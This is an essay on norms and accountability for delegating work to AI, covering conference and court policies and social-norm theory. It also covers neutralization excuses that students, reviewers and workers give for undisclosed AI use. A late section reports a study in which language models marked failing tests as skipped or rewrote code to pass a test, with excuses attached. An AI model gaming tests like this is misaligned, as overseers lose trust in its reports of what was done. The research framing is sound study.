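# How norms against delegating work to AI erode, and what that means for accountability

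## What do the norms against delegating work to AI require?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent text on request, in late 2022. Since then, schools, scientific journals, courts and employers have had to decide which work people must still do without AI, and when they must disclose AI's help. Some wrote rules, while in other places students and staff worked out unwritten ones. The "AI policy" of a course or journal usually combines three rules, and any one of them can hold without the others.

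The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepts or rejects each paper largely based on reports from a few other researchers who review it. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* lets reviewers use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, under certain conditions. A reviewer who uses an LLM for any part of a report must also submit an original assessment that they wrote themselves, and ICLR treats using AI for that assessment as misrepresentation. The reviewer must also tell the organizers about the AI use and give them what they typed into the tool. If the report contains a falsehood that the LLM made up, ICLR punishes the reviewer and may go as far as rejecting every paper they have written.

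ICLR makes three separate demands. The *do-it-yourself rule* requires a person to do a given piece of work themselves rather than leave it to AI. The *disclosure rule* requires anyone who used AI to say so. The *responsibility rule* holds whoever signs or submits the work responsible for all of it, however they made it.

A reviewer can break any one of these rules and keep the other two. If she asks an LLM what is wrong with the paper and copies down the answer, but reports this on the form and checks and stands behind every line, she breaks only the do-it-yourself rule. If a colleague reads the paper, writes up his own view, has the LLM smooth the English, and checks the result, but leaves the AI question on the form blank, he breaks only the disclosure rule, because the judgment is his and he will defend it. Another reviewer writes her own assessment and declares the polishing, but the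 polishing changed "the proof is hard to follow" to "the proof is wrong". If she blames the software when the paper's authors complain, she breaks only the responsibility rule.

Institutions also combine the rules differently. For papers, though not for reviews, ICLR has largely dropped the do-it-yourself rule. In its policies for the 2026 conference, it told authors to disclose any use of an LLM and added that even if an LLM produced an entire piece of research, "we still require a human author for accountability". NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, relaxes the disclosure rule instead: authors need not declare AI that only edited their text, but they remain fully responsible for everything in it. In England and Wales, the interim report *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), from the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body on the civil courts, proposes different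 rules for different documents. According to the Legal Futures article *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*, lawyers would have to declare that they did not use AI to prepare witness statements for trial. For most other court documents, they would not have to declare anything, as long as a named lawyer takes professional responsibility.

### What the rules protect

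A teacher assigns an undergraduate essay on the causes of the First World War so that the student will learn by writing it, and so that the teacher can see what the student has learned. *It's OK Because* (Kim, Toyama and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of American undergraduates, describes an implicit contract behind such assignments: instructors support students' learning, and students in return don't pretend to knowledge they lack. An essay written by an LLM defeats both purposes of the assignment, even if every sentence in it is true. Teachers used to be able to infer knowledge and effort from a good essay because it was hard to write one without both, and LLM use makes that inference unreliable.

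A legal brief is nearly the reverse case. The client and the judge want an accurate and persuasive document and have little interest in how hard the lawyer found it to write. Here the responsibility rule carries most of the weight, and what it protects is reliability: LLMs sometimes invent cases and citations, and a lawyer with a license to lose has a reason to check. (Witness statements are an exception, since their value lies in what the witness actually remembers.)

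Authors want referee reports to be accurate, but they also expect the judgment of a fellow expert. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explained how they had set the rules for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Their top priority was that reviewers should not delegate the evaluation of papers to LLMs. Senior researchers had warned them that such delegation produces worse reviews and erodes authors' trust in the process.

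ICLR bases its requirement to disclose LLM use on older lines in its code of ethics, which tell researchers to acknowledge all contributions and say that contributors should expect credit for their work. Taken literally, this is an odd basis, since an LLM doesn't benefit from credit. The requirement makes more sense as a way to limit how much credit the human takes and to suggest to readers which parts to check.

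### Norms as expectations

A written policy does not by itself give a group a norm. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), reserves the term "social norm" for informal rules, as opposed to laws and codes, and defines such a norm by the beliefs and preferences of the people who live under it. Her definition, in the opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, runs roughly as follows. A rule R for situations of type S is a social norm in a population if enough of its members

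- know that R exists and applies to S, and
- prefer to follow R in S, *on condition that* they believe (a) that enough others follow it, and (b) that enough others expect them to follow it, and may punish them if they do not.

The belief in (a) is an *empirical expectation*, a belief about what other people do. The belief in (b) is a *normative expectation*, here meaning a belief about what other people think one ought to do. Both differ from a person's own opinion of what is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), the difference matters because often only the normative expectation affects what someone does.

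The condition in the second clause matters most because social norms in Bicchieri's sense require people to act against their narrow self-interest, and most will do so only if others do too. Writing an essay takes an evening, while generating one with an LLM takes a minute. A student who would write her own essay whatever the rest of the class did is following a personal or moral rule. If she writes it because she thinks most of the class does the same, she is following a social norm, and she may stop once she decides that they don't, even if nothing else she believes has changed.

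On Bicchieri's account, a norm can also exist while hardly anyone obeys it, because she counts the people who would follow a rule under the right conditions separately from the people who believe those conditions hold. A rule that students do their own work could therefore survive in a class where nearly everyone has stopped following it, and students could in principle return to it if they came to believe that others were following it again. People differ in how many others must follow a rule before they will, which is one reason a norm can collapse suddenly. "Norm erosion" can mean that fewer people follow a rule, that people believe fewer others follow it, or that fewer people think it right, and any of these can happen without the others.

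AI use is also hard to observe, because other people see only the results. A teacher sees the essay and classmates may hear about the grade, but nobody watches the student write. Bicchieri discusses the same difficulty for norms about private conduct, such as premarital sex. People judge how well the norm is holding from consequences that a careful rule-breaker can avoid, and a norm can keep its public support even when people often break it in private.

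### Accountability

The responsibility rule settles who should answer for a piece of work, but not whether anyone makes them answer. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European government, Mark Bovens complained that "accountability" had come to mean almost anything good. He defined it narrowly as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a manager, a court or a professional association. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose any, but they have to be possible. Otherwise, Bovens argues, the actor is only supplying information.

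ICLR's arrangement for reviewers fits this definition closely. The reviewer is the actor and the senior organizers are the forum. The organizers can question the reviewer about the self-written assessment and the record of prompts, and they can reject the reviewer's own papers. If ICLR removed any of these elements, the reviewer would no longer be accountable in Bovens's sense, even if ICLR kept the responsibility rule in its policy unchanged.

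Bovens insists that transparency alone is not accountability, because it does not guarantee that any particular forum will look. A paper that ends with the line "we used AI tools for editing" meets a disclosure rule, but if nobody reads the line or can act on it, its authors have not accounted to anyone. ICLR presumably wants a human name on research that an LLM did from start to finish because the organizers can question a person and refuse that person's next paper.

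### Where the line runs

All this assumes that people know which work the do-it-yourself rule covers, and often they do not. Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 undergraduates from 12 American universities, all of whom used AI for writing assignments at least sometimes. The researchers also looked at the students' chat logs and, for 14 of them, at the AI policy of the course. They found that ideas about acceptable AI use in a single course live in at least five places:

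1. what the teacher intends,
2. the written rule in the syllabus or assignment,
3. the student's reading or memory of that rule,
4. the student's own standard,
5. what the student does.

Any of these can differ from the others. One student's syllabus allowed AI for idea generation, and the student thought this included copying and pasting AI-written text. The instructor may well not have meant that, but the syllabus didn't specify, and Kim and colleagues could only presume because they interviewed no instructors. One of the researchers, who teaches, needed several rounds of a course to write a policy that matched what they had in mind. Other students misremembered their policy or confused it with another course's. Many knew the rule but applied one that made more sense to them. Some fell short of their own standard. Two of these students believed that AI help was fine as long as they didn't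 paste in its text, and didn't realize they had done so until the researchers compared their essays with their chat logs.

Some students break a rule against AI because they misread the syllabus, while others understand the rule and ignore it. The teacher receives the same essay either way. One student used AI even though the instructor had banned it so emphatically that the student could act out the ban for the interviewer. Clearer wording would prevent only some of these violations.

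*The New Calculator?* (Simkute, Kewenig and colleagues, 2025), an earlier British study, suggests that wording may not be the main obstacle. It reports interviews with 26 students and 11 educators at two universities between December 2023 and February 2024. One of the universities had published guidance in March 2023 saying that students must acknowledge AI use and that generating any part of an assignment with AI is misconduct. Even so, across the two universities, 17 of the students thought the official position was unclear, 9 knew of guidelines but had not read them, and 9 of the educators were unaware of any. The students were volunteers and probably keener on AI than most, but they still described unspoken rules of their own, which amount to a disclosure rule and a loose do-it-yourself rule: reference AI, edit its output rather than paste it, and let it assist you without doing the work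 for you.

Even carefully drafted rules run into trouble, because AI help comes in degrees and a rule has to draw a line somewhere. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* separates research tasks for which authors must disclose AI use from those for which disclosure is only recommended. Disclosure is required for "implement methods" but only recommended for "create or edit software code", although in machine learning the first consists largely of the second. It is also required for translation but only recommended for drafting parts of the paper. ICML's more permissive policy lets reviewers polish their prose with an LLM but forbids them to ask it for an outline or for the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that once polishing is allowed, some detection tools cannot catch violations, since a detector that finds AI wording cannot distinguish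 a polished review from a delegated one.

### The calculator argument

Some people argue that the do-it-yourself rule is mistaken. They usually compare AI to the calculator, which schools came to accept and then built into their teaching. Four of the students Simkute and colleagues interviewed likened AI to earlier technologies such as calculators or the internet, and ten thought universities should catch up and embrace it. Others compare AI to a human editor or a university writing center, whose help many courses allow.

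Comparing AI to a calculator is persuasive when the task is not meant to teach or test the delegated skill. A physics examiner allows calculators because the exam tests physics, and similarly a chemistry student might let an LLM fix the grammar of a lab report. But children still learn their multiplication tables without a calculator. Kim and colleagues use the same analogy to make the opposite point, likening the wide availability of AI tools to giving calculators to primary-school pupils who are still learning to multiply.

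Lodge, Yang and colleagues, in *It's not like a calculator*, reject the calculator as a model for how students will use generative AI. The University of Western Australia's *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'* gives one reason, which is that a language model isn't confined to one narrow domain as a calculator is. This seems the more serious objection, because a calculator leaves the student to set up the problem, while an LLM can set it up, solve it and write the explanation. A teacher who allows an LLM therefore can't rely on the rest of the task to teach the student. The comparison with an editor has a different weakness. Authors commonly thank their editors in print, so the comparison gives no reason to drop the disclosure rule, even if it undermines the do-it-yourself rule.

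Arguing openly against a rule is different from evading it. In November 2025 ICML's organizers asked 500 past reviewers which of two policies they would rather work under. Of the 74 who replied, about 40% strongly preferred a complete ban on LLMs and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. ICML then adopted both and matched papers with willing reviewers, so reviewers assigned to the permissive policy had no reason to hide LLM use that it allowed. But according to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), 398 reviewers used LLMs in ways they had explicitly agreed not to, so the conference rejected 497 papers in which they had a stake, about 2% of all submissions.

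## How do people justify AI use that they keep quiet about?

The 398 ICML reviewers had all agreed to the rule they broke, so ignorance is a poor explanation for what they did. Criminologists in the 1950s faced a similar puzzle about teenagers who seemed to believe in the law but kept breaking it. In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) doubted the popular theory that delinquents belonged to a subculture whose values reversed those of respectable society. They argued that many delinquents feel guilty or ashamed when caught, whereas someone who believed in theft would feel indignant. Many also admire honest people and have rules about whom they may steal from. Sykes and Matza conceded that much of the evidence for guilt came from clinicians' impressions, but they thought it a mistake to ignore that evidence.

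Sykes and Matza start from the fact that rules have exceptions. Almost everyone thinks killing is wrong but exempts soldiers in combat, and criminal law recognizes exceptions such as self-defense, necessity and insanity. Sykes and Matza proposed that delinquents add exceptions that they find convincing but a court would not. A *neutralization* is a justification of this kind, which lets people break a rule they still accept without feeling like rule-breakers. Someone can therefore sincerely condemn theft and still steal. Sykes and Matza also thought that the justification often comes before the act and makes it possible, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

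### The five techniques

Sykes and Matza sorted these excuses into five techniques. Most of them appear in Kim and colleagues' interviews with students about AI and in an earlier study, *Examining Student and Teacher Perspectives on Undisclosed Use of Generative AI* (Adnin, Pandkar and colleagues, 2025). That study surveyed 97 college students in mid-2024 and interviewed 15 who did not always disclose their AI use.

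In a *denial of responsibility*, the offender blames something outside his control, such as his parents or his neighborhood. One student told Adnin and colleagues that he had no choice but to copy from ChatGPT if teachers taught badly and then set very hard assignments.

A *denial of injury* concedes the act but not the harm. Vandals call it mischief, and car thieves say they were borrowing the car. Of the 88 surveyed students who did not always disclose their AI use, 69% agreed that keeping quiet harmed no one. (The survey supplied the statement, so the figure shows how many students accept this excuse, and fewer might have come up with it themselves.)

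*Denial of the victim* takes two forms. The offender may say that the victim deserved it, as when someone robs a crooked shopkeeper. Or the victim may be so distant or abstract that the offender hardly thinks of anyone. AI makes the second form easier, because a student who copies from a chatbot can't picture a person whose words they took, as they could if they had copied from a classmate. One student in Kim and colleagues' study reasoned that pasting AI text was probably fine since no human had written it. The student was treating plagiarism only as theft from an author and overlooking the teacher, whom the essay misleads.

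People who use *condemnation of the condemners* shift attention to their accuser's faults. A student told Adnin and colleagues that teachers wrote exam questions with ChatGPT, and that students could tell by reading them. In the survey, 57% justified their silence on the ground that instructors used AI to create assignments. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because exams test students' learning, not the teacher's. But it has some force against teachers who demand that students disclose AI use without disclosing their own.

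In the last technique, the *appeal to higher loyalties*, people justify breaking the law by their loyalty to a friend or a gang. An AI example would be a student who has a chatbot write her share of a group project to avoid letting the others down. The student interviews contain little of this, perhaps because most coursework is done and graded individually.

### Later additions

Researchers applied the theory to student cheating well before ChatGPT. When they asked students what could justify cheating, many answers fit the five techniques, but some needed new categories. Criminologists studying other offenses also found justifications that didn't fit, and kept extending the list. One addition is the *defense of necessity*, the claim that no acceptable alternative existed. A student who had secretly used ChatGPT told Adnin and colleagues that she probably shouldn't have, but had to in order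 to pass the course. Another is *postponement*, in which the offender puts off the moral question. Some students submitted AI-written assignments, planning to study the material properly before the final exam.

By the 2010s the list was long and full of overlaps. Kaptein and van Helvoort (2018), in *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, collected 1,251 different excuses from the literature and sorted them into 60 subtechniques, 12 techniques and four groups:

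- distorting the facts ("I hardly used it"),
- negating the norm ("that rule isn't meant for busywork"),
- blaming the circumstances ("I had three deadlines that week"),
- hiding behind oneself ("I'm just lazy").

The AI examples here are invented, but they show why the excuses come in this order. A student who says she hardly used AI can, once her teacher sees the chat log, say instead that the rule was never meant for this sort of assignment. If that fails, she can blame the deadlines, and then her own weakness. She can't easily go the other way, because blaming a deadline already admits that she did something that needs an excuse. Kaptein and van Helvoort predict that people will prefer excuses from early in the sequence, which leave them more to fall back on, but they had not yet tested this. To check the categories, they had nine academics and practitioners sort 30 sample excuses, and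 the sorters chose the intended technique 93% of the time.

Kaptein and van Helvoort also consider the psychologist Albert Bandura's *moral disengagement* a largely overlapping idea. The term covers the ways people switch off self-blame for conduct that breaks their own standards.

### Twenty-three rationalizations

Kim and colleagues interviewed students in video calls of about an hour. They went through the chat logs with each student, then asked about the course's AI policy and about ethics. From the interviews, they picked out every passage in which a student described or justified AI use. They grouped similar passages without a framework fixed in advance, and ended up with 23 rationalizations in six classes.

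The number 23 depends on how finely the researchers divided the material, and another team might have counted 15 or 30. It is better evidence that the excuses vary than of how common any one of them is. The table compares the six classes with the 1957 techniques. Kim and colleagues did not design their classes to match those techniques, so the right-hand column involves some judgment.

| Class | What students said makes it OK | Closest classic technique |
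|---|---|---|
| Victimless behavior | No human wrote the text; AI blends many sources and so copies none | Denial of injury, denial of the victim |
| Minimal AI contribution | The assignment is busywork; AI supplies only facts, which nobody owns; AI is like a grammar checker or the writing center | Denial of injury, in part |
| Ex ante contribution (before the AI writes) | My ideas; my directions; my choice of sources | None |
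| Post hoc contribution (after the AI writes) | I used only parts of it; my paraphrasing; my verification; my style | None |
| Responsibility denial | Everyone does it; AI is inevitable; instructors don't care; there are no clear rules yet; nothing will happen to me; the AI did it, or I didn't mean to | Denial of responsibility, condemnation of the condemners |
| Perceived benefit | It saves time; I still learn; AI writes better than I do; I mean to learn; the result is better | None, though lack of time can amount to necessity |

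Students most often said the assignment was busywork, and they often added that AI saved time. One student saw no point in reading all the material for assignments that were long but not difficult. Another preferred to spend the time with his girlfriend. These students may still accept that they should do the work themselves when they think it is worth doing. But that leaves students to decide which assignments are worth doing, usually before they have done them.

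Some entries in the table may not be neutralizations. A student who submitted AI text with a guilty conscience, knowing that nothing would happen, had calculated the risk but hadn't justified the act. "Everyone does it" is an excuse if the student thinks that people should write their own essays whatever others do. But it may instead mean that Bicchieri's condition, that enough others follow the rule, no longer holds, in which case the student has no accepted rule to neutralize. For example, one student complained that if everyone else used ChatGPT, they would each be four hours ahead of the one person who didn't.

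### When no rule seems broken

Two classes, which together contain seven of the 23 rationalizations, have no good match among the original five. In both, the student claims to be the author. One student said that they came up with the prompts and the AI came up with the essay, and treated the prompts as the essential work. Another paraphrased an AI essay sentence by sentence and regarded the result as their own words. A third had spent a long time training ChatGPT to sound like her and was confident that anything it wrote would sound like her.

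The original theory includes some relabeling, as when a boy who takes a car calls it borrowing, but he doesn't think he owns the car. The student who says "my ideas" or "my style" thinks the essay is hers, and if she is right, she has broken no rule and has nothing to excuse. Her case is a problem for a theory about people who break rules they accept. She might sign a statement that the essay is her own work without feeling guilty, or leave a disclosure form blank because she thinks there is nothing to disclose. A reminder about honesty might trouble someone with a guilty conscience, but it would not trouble her. Her teacher would have to argue with her about what counts as writing.

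Neutralization and redefinition also erode a norm in different ways. When students only make excuses, they still believe they should do their own work, but fewer of them do. Redefining authorship lets everyone keep endorsing "do your own work" even as that comes to require only having an idea for an essay, not writing it. A survey that asked students whether they supported the rule would find no erosion.

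Kaptein and van Helvoort's scheme fits this claim better than the original five techniques do, because half of it consists of ways to deny that anything wrong took place. One of its subtechniques is to relabel an act so that the rule doesn't cover it, as when corrupt officials speak of hospitality. "My paraphrasing" could be an example, but classifying it this way doesn't settle whether the student believes it. Some students who said that paraphrasing made the text theirs still ran their drafts through AI detectors before submitting them, perhaps because they had doubts, or only because they knew their teachers would disagree. Kim and colleagues also observe that students claimed ownership when it earned them credit and disclaimed it when they risked blame. One student argued that if the AI plagiarized anything, the AI was the plagiarist. It would be hard to sincerely believe both that the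 text is yours and that any plagiarism in it is the AI's, though the two claims may come from different students.

Some of these claims are true in other settings. For a legal brief, careful checking matters more than who wrote the draft. But the student who says "my verification" is in effect using evidence that she kept the responsibility rule as proof that she kept the do-it-yourself rule. "My ideas" fairly describes what an executive contributes to a speech that somebody else writes. But several students said they had ideas they could not articulate, and writing assignments exist in large part to teach students to articulate ideas.

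### Calling it wrong, excusing it, calling it wrong again

Students rarely kept to one reason. Kim and colleagues show this by following one participant, P6, through a whole interview. P6 began by conceding that pasting in AI text is unethical when a course forbids it or requires disclosure, and added that they often said nothing because instructors would find AI use hard to prove. P6 then described essays as among the more ethical uses, because they changed the AI's text until it contained only words they agreed with.

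P6 soon condemned the conduct again, saying that using AI against a course's explicit ban and not citing it was "definitely unethical, even though I still do it". If a teacher wanted no AI at all, P6 would use it anyway, "but I'm lying to them now, and that's wrong". P6 then made more excuses, saying that they used AI most in classes they only wanted to pass, and that using it was more ethical for someone trying to get something out of it, even if that was partly saved time. P6 considered using AI for discussion posts less ethical, because they had neither read the textbook nor added any thoughts. Near the end, P6 worried about losing the ability to put thoughts into words in conversation, but admitted to forgetting this worry whenever an assignment was due.

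P6's excuses and self-criticism are mostly about different rules. "Words I agree with" and "a class I just want to pass" are reasons why it might be acceptable for AI to do the work, but they don't address whether it is acceptable to hide this from the teacher, which P6 hardly tries to defend. The only reason P6 gives for staying silent, that teachers can't prove anything, explains the silence but doesn't justify it. At least for this student, the disclosure rule seems to have kept more of its moral force than the rule against having AI do the work, although P6 breaks both.

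Of the 20 students, 15 reasoned in this back-and-forth way. This fits Sykes and Matza's view that excuses only partly protect people from guilt. But the interviews themselves may have produced some of the wavering. Several students said they had not thought about the ethics of their AI use until the interviewer asked, so they may have been inventing excuses on the spot. Other students made little effort to excuse themselves, which suggests that people can break a rule they accept simply because they want something else more. One set ethical concerns aside because of a major exam, and another pasted in a conclusion against what they called their moral compass, explaining that they had to balance morals against time.

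### Reasons for secrecy

People can have a reason for hiding AI use without thinking it is right. Adnin and colleagues asked students about their reasons and their justifications separately. Among the 88 who did not always disclose their AI use, 54% said they kept quiet because others would judge them, 44% because they would face a penalty, and 39% to keep an advantage over their peers. Thirty-seven percent agreed that they hid it because it felt like cheating, as the theory would predict of people who still accept the rule. As for justifications, 66% agreed that AI is like Grammarly, a program that corrects grammar, and slightly more agreed that secrecy harms no one.

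When the survey asked students how they felt about not disclosing their AI use, 42% said they did not feel guilty. Students who had successfully neutralized their guilt would answer this way, but so would students who had little to feel guilty about. Just over half of all the students surveyed had permission to use AI in their coursework, and only 18 of the 97 said they did not. Many were therefore hiding something allowed, and the social disapproval they risked by admitting it probably explains that better than any theory of excuses.

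The interviews also show that the excuses have limits. One accounting student was comfortable using ChatGPT for theory questions, comparing it to an easier Google search, but would not let it do a balance sheet for her. She said that would be cheating and would leave her unable to do the task on her internship. Sykes and Matza noticed something similar in delinquents who would steal, but not from their friends, and took it as a sign that these delinquents had not abandoned the rule against stealing.

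### The same excuses at work

Outside education, freelancers give many of the same reasons. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed 41 freelancers and then surveyed freelancers and clients. Some called AI just a tool, and others compared it to Microsoft Office. Several said that nobody had ever told them what to do, much as students say that there are no clear rules yet. Workers also feared falling behind, or losing jobs to people overseas who charge half as much. One took a client's order for 500 spreadsheet tasks by the following Wednesday as a "clear green light" for AI. This is both an excuse and an inference about what the client wants. The inference may often be correct, since most of the clients surveyed allowed some AI use.

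Many freelancers justified not disclosing their AI use by assuming that clients could recognize AI work on sight, so staying quiet hid nothing from them. One freelancer who also taught reasoned that he could tell when his students used AI, so clients could presumably tell too, and that clients who didn't object were consenting. But clients were much less sure that they could recognize AI work, and rated their confidence only slightly above the middle of a five-point scale.

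The freelancer who supplied the study's title made a different argument, that the benefits of using AI far outweigh the risk of offending a client. This argument relies on the client's forgiveness and does little to show that the conduct is acceptable. In a later stage, Hwang and colleagues showed 100 other freelancers some real client policies. When a policy banned AI, clients expected workers who broke the ban to say so, but workers often took the ban as a reason to stay silent, because disclosure would only confirm the misconduct.

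Necessity is a stronger justification for blind and low-vision software professionals. Of eight participants in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) whose employers banned generative AI, five used it secretly. They didn't want to give up the productivity it brought them, especially as workers with a visual impairment, and one described weighing secret use against keeping the job. Condemnation of the condemners also appears at work, in a mild form. In another interview study, *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a worker described older colleagues as set in their ways and inclined to look down on AI, and said it was "best not to agitate them" by mentioning it, which makes concealment sound almost considerate.

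Much larger but shallower evidence comes from *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026), which analyzed 1,250 short interviews about AI at work that an AI system had conducted for the company Anthropic. One early-years educator had given an AI past observations of children as examples, and the AI now wrote the daily notes to parents in the same style. The educator told no colleagues, but reasoned that the language was the educator's own. The students who appealed to "my style" gave a similar justification, but the educator had no grade at stake. Another worker added grammatical errors to AI-written reports, partly so that colleagues would not compare themselves with a perfect standard and feel inadequate. Of the justifications in these interviews, this is about the closest to an appeal to higher loyalties.

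Most workers who hid how little effort a task had taken gave no elaborate justification. Van Nuenen and colleagues used a language model to classify what AI concealed in each account and whether the worker resisted the concealment or went along with it. Where AI concealed effort, attention or uncertainty, workers went along with it in 822 cases and resisted in 50. The researchers then read 207 cases themselves, looking for justifications. Workers who resisted concealment appealed to their accountability for the work in 94% of cases, compared with 21% for workers who went along with it. The researchers conclude that efficiency is the moral default in many workplaces, so the workers who feel a need to explain themselves are those who refuse to hide saved effort.

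That conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the evidence. The interviews lasted 10 to 15 minutes and asked about AI use in general, so people may have excuses that they weren't prompted to give. Still, it suggests that the student findings may not fully apply to workers. A student who hands in an AI essay knows that the assignment was meant to make them put in the effort. An employer who pays for a finished report may never have said that the effort mattered, and workers who see no rule that they must do the work themselves have nothing to neutralize. Yet some of them hide the time they save. One software developer finished a task in 16 minutes, kept the rest of the day for a long weekend and did not tell the employer. The developers on that team discussed their AI tools freely among themselves but concealed them completely from management, so they evidently expected someone to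 object.

### Excuses from language models

Language models can produce the same excuses when they take shortcuts. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested seven models on dilemmas in which they could do a task honestly or take a shortcut, such as marking a failing software test as skipped. The models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 answers under ordinary instructions, and in 64 of 700 when the prompt told them to assume human impulses such as stress and self-preservation. All 64 came from three models. Their shortcut answers contained an average of 3.23 neutralization techniques, compared with 0.02 in their honest answers. Denial of responsibility and necessity each appeared in more than 90% of the shortcut answers. Because the models learned from human writing and the prompt asked for human weakness, the result mainly confirms that these excuses closely accompany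 rule-breaking in what people write. In separate coding tasks, where one test contradicted the written specification, some models changed the code to pass the test. Ozer and Nti quote reasoning in which a model called the tests "the source of truth", which would mean that it had broken no rule. They chose such excerpts as illustrations and did not count them, but this reasoning is closer to the "my style" justification than to anything on the 1957 list.

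## Do the justifications lead to the rule-breaking or only follow it?

Sykes and Matza thought that an excuse often comes before the act and makes it possible. If that is true of AI use, a teacher who convinces her students that an assignment isn't busywork should receive fewer AI-written essays. If students only think up the excuse afterwards, she may receive just as many, but the students will feel worse about them. Most researchers have studied this by surveying students on how far they agree with a list of excuses and how much they cheat.

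### What the surveys found

In *Cheating with ChatGPT and Techniques of Neutralization*, Hawdon, Costello and Reichelmann (2025) surveyed undergraduates across the United States. Students who agreed more with excuses for cheating had cheated more often in the past year and were more likely to cheat with AI. The same was true of students whose peers broke rules. Students with a stronger sense of guilt cheated less. Low self-control predicted cheating with AI but not how often students cheated overall, perhaps because a chatbot makes it easy to cheat on impulse.

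Flutti, Travaini and colleagues (2026), in *Neutralization techniques and academic dishonesty among Italian university students*, asked 205 students to rate nine excuses, and then to rate 23 kinds of academic dishonesty from "I would never do it" to "I would do it regularly". The list of dishonest acts dates from 2018 and covers topics such as exams, plagiarism and lying about assignments, but not AI. Students' scores for the excuses and for the dishonest acts had a correlation of 0.63, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

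Squaring 0.63 gives 0.40, so the two scores share 40% of their variance. If a researcher guesses each student's dishonesty score from their excuse score, her squared errors will be 40% smaller on average than if she guesses the average for everyone. Her typical error will shrink less, from about 0.43 points to 0.33 on a five-point scale. This doesn't mean that excuses cause 40% of cheating.

Denial of responsibility had the strongest link with dishonesty (0.57), followed by condemnation of the condemners (0.56), appeal to higher loyalties (0.45) and denial of injury (0.37). The squares of these four figures add up to 98% of the variance, but all the excuses together explain only 40%, because students who accept one excuse tend to accept others. Kaptein and van Helvoort cite a warning from the criminologists Maruna and Copes that such overlap may be one reason why studies of neutralization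 have conflicting results.

The true link between excuses and conduct is probably weaker than 0.63. Both scores come from the same person in the same sitting, and a student who wants to look honest will reject the excuses and also deny the cheating. That alone produces a correlation, even if excuses have no effect on what anyone does. The Italian questionnaire also asked what students *would* do, so a student who thinks cheating is no big deal might score high on both halves without having cheated much. (Careless answers push the other way and weaken a correlation, but they are unlikely to cancel this out.)

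Surveys sometimes measure the excuse and the outcome with nearly the same question. *Plagiarism or Productivity?* (Miranda, Manalese and colleagues, 2026) measured five forms of moral disengagement in 418 Filipino students who had used ChatGPT. Blaming institutions and circumstances best predicted a favorable attitude to ChatGPT (standardized coefficient 0.319), closely followed by minimizing the harm (0.313). Attitude, in turn, best predicted the intention to use it. These results are better evidence about who likes ChatGPT than about who breaks rules with it. The "blame" statements included the claims that students use ChatGPT more when school policies are unclear, and that teachers who discourage AI should guide students better. Someone who has never broken a rule could agree with both. The outcome was the intention to use ChatGPT at all, and one of the three statements that measured it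 was about using ChatGPT unless strict rules prohibit it, which comes close to saying that the student would obey such rules.

Two other surveys asked about misconduct with AI more directly. In *AI's learning paradox*, Theoharakis, Mylonopoulos and Papadopoulou (2025) surveyed 226 graduate business students in the UK about conduct such as hiding AI use, disguising AI text or knowingly violating a policy. Moral disengagement correlated with misconduct at 0.59, but its standardized coefficient was only 0.19 after controlling for other factors, including past cheating and habitual AI use. The coefficient for habitual use was twice as large (0.38), which suggests that some students turn to AI without deliberating enough to need an excuse. But if excuses help students form the habit, 0.19 leaves out part of their effect.

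Yang (2026), in *Generative AI-related academic misconduct among medical students*, asked 359 students at a Chinese university whether they had submitted AI-generated work without the required disclosure in the past year, or used AI rewording to evade detection. The odds that a student had done either were 1.86 times as high for each standard deviation increase in agreement with excuses for AI use, and 2.31 times as high for each standard deviation increase in the belief that peers were submitting undisclosed AI work. The margins of error overlap too much to rank the two, but the second result is what Bicchieri's account would predict, because a belief about what peers do is an empirical expectation, not a justification.

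### Which comes first?

A student who submits an AI-written essay may say that everyone does it. She may have told herself this the night before, and would otherwise have written the essay herself. Or she may have pasted in the text in a panic and thought of the excuse later, when a friend asked her about it. Or she may never have cared much about the rule, which made her quick to use AI and ready to agree with any excuse on a questionnaire. A one-time survey could find the same correlation between agreeing with excuses and using AI in all three cases.

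Researchers often try to answer this question by fitting a model that assumes an order. In the model from *Bridging the Divide*, a study of academic dishonesty, "It's morally wrong" and "I'm responsible" are followed by "It's not my fault", and then by "I did it". The model in *How peer behavior shapes academic misconduct* starts with the belief that peers cheat, which is associated with more disengagement, then less shame, then a greater willingness to cheat. These sequences are plausible, but the researchers chose them, and a good fit doesn't show that the steps happened in that order.

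Flutti and colleagues also reversed their analysis, predicting excuses from cheating instead of cheating from excuses, and found the link just as robust. The two results had to match, because using the same students and background variables gives the same test statistic in both directions (here, 11.09). Flutti and colleagues call this consistent with excuses and cheating influencing each other, but any correlation would be.

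Personality or pressure may produce both the justifications and the rule-breaking. In *The role of personality traits and moral disengagement in academic dishonesty*, students prone to negative emotions reported more moral disengagement and more dishonesty, and agreeable students reported less of each. Students' personalities are usually formed before they are assigned any particular essay, so personality could come before both the excuse and the cheating. An excuse could then be mostly a sign of a student's personality or of how much pressure they are under, and arguing with it would do little to prevent cheating.

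The idea that excuses come first also faces the logical objection that nobody can excuse something they haven't done yet. The usual reply is that people anticipate guilt and deal with it in advance. Alternatively, excuses may do little to lead people to break a rule but help them keep breaking it. A student might submit her first AI essay in a panic at 2 a.m., decide the next day that the assignment was pointless, and find it much easier to submit the second. In that case the excuse follows the first violation and contributes to later ones.

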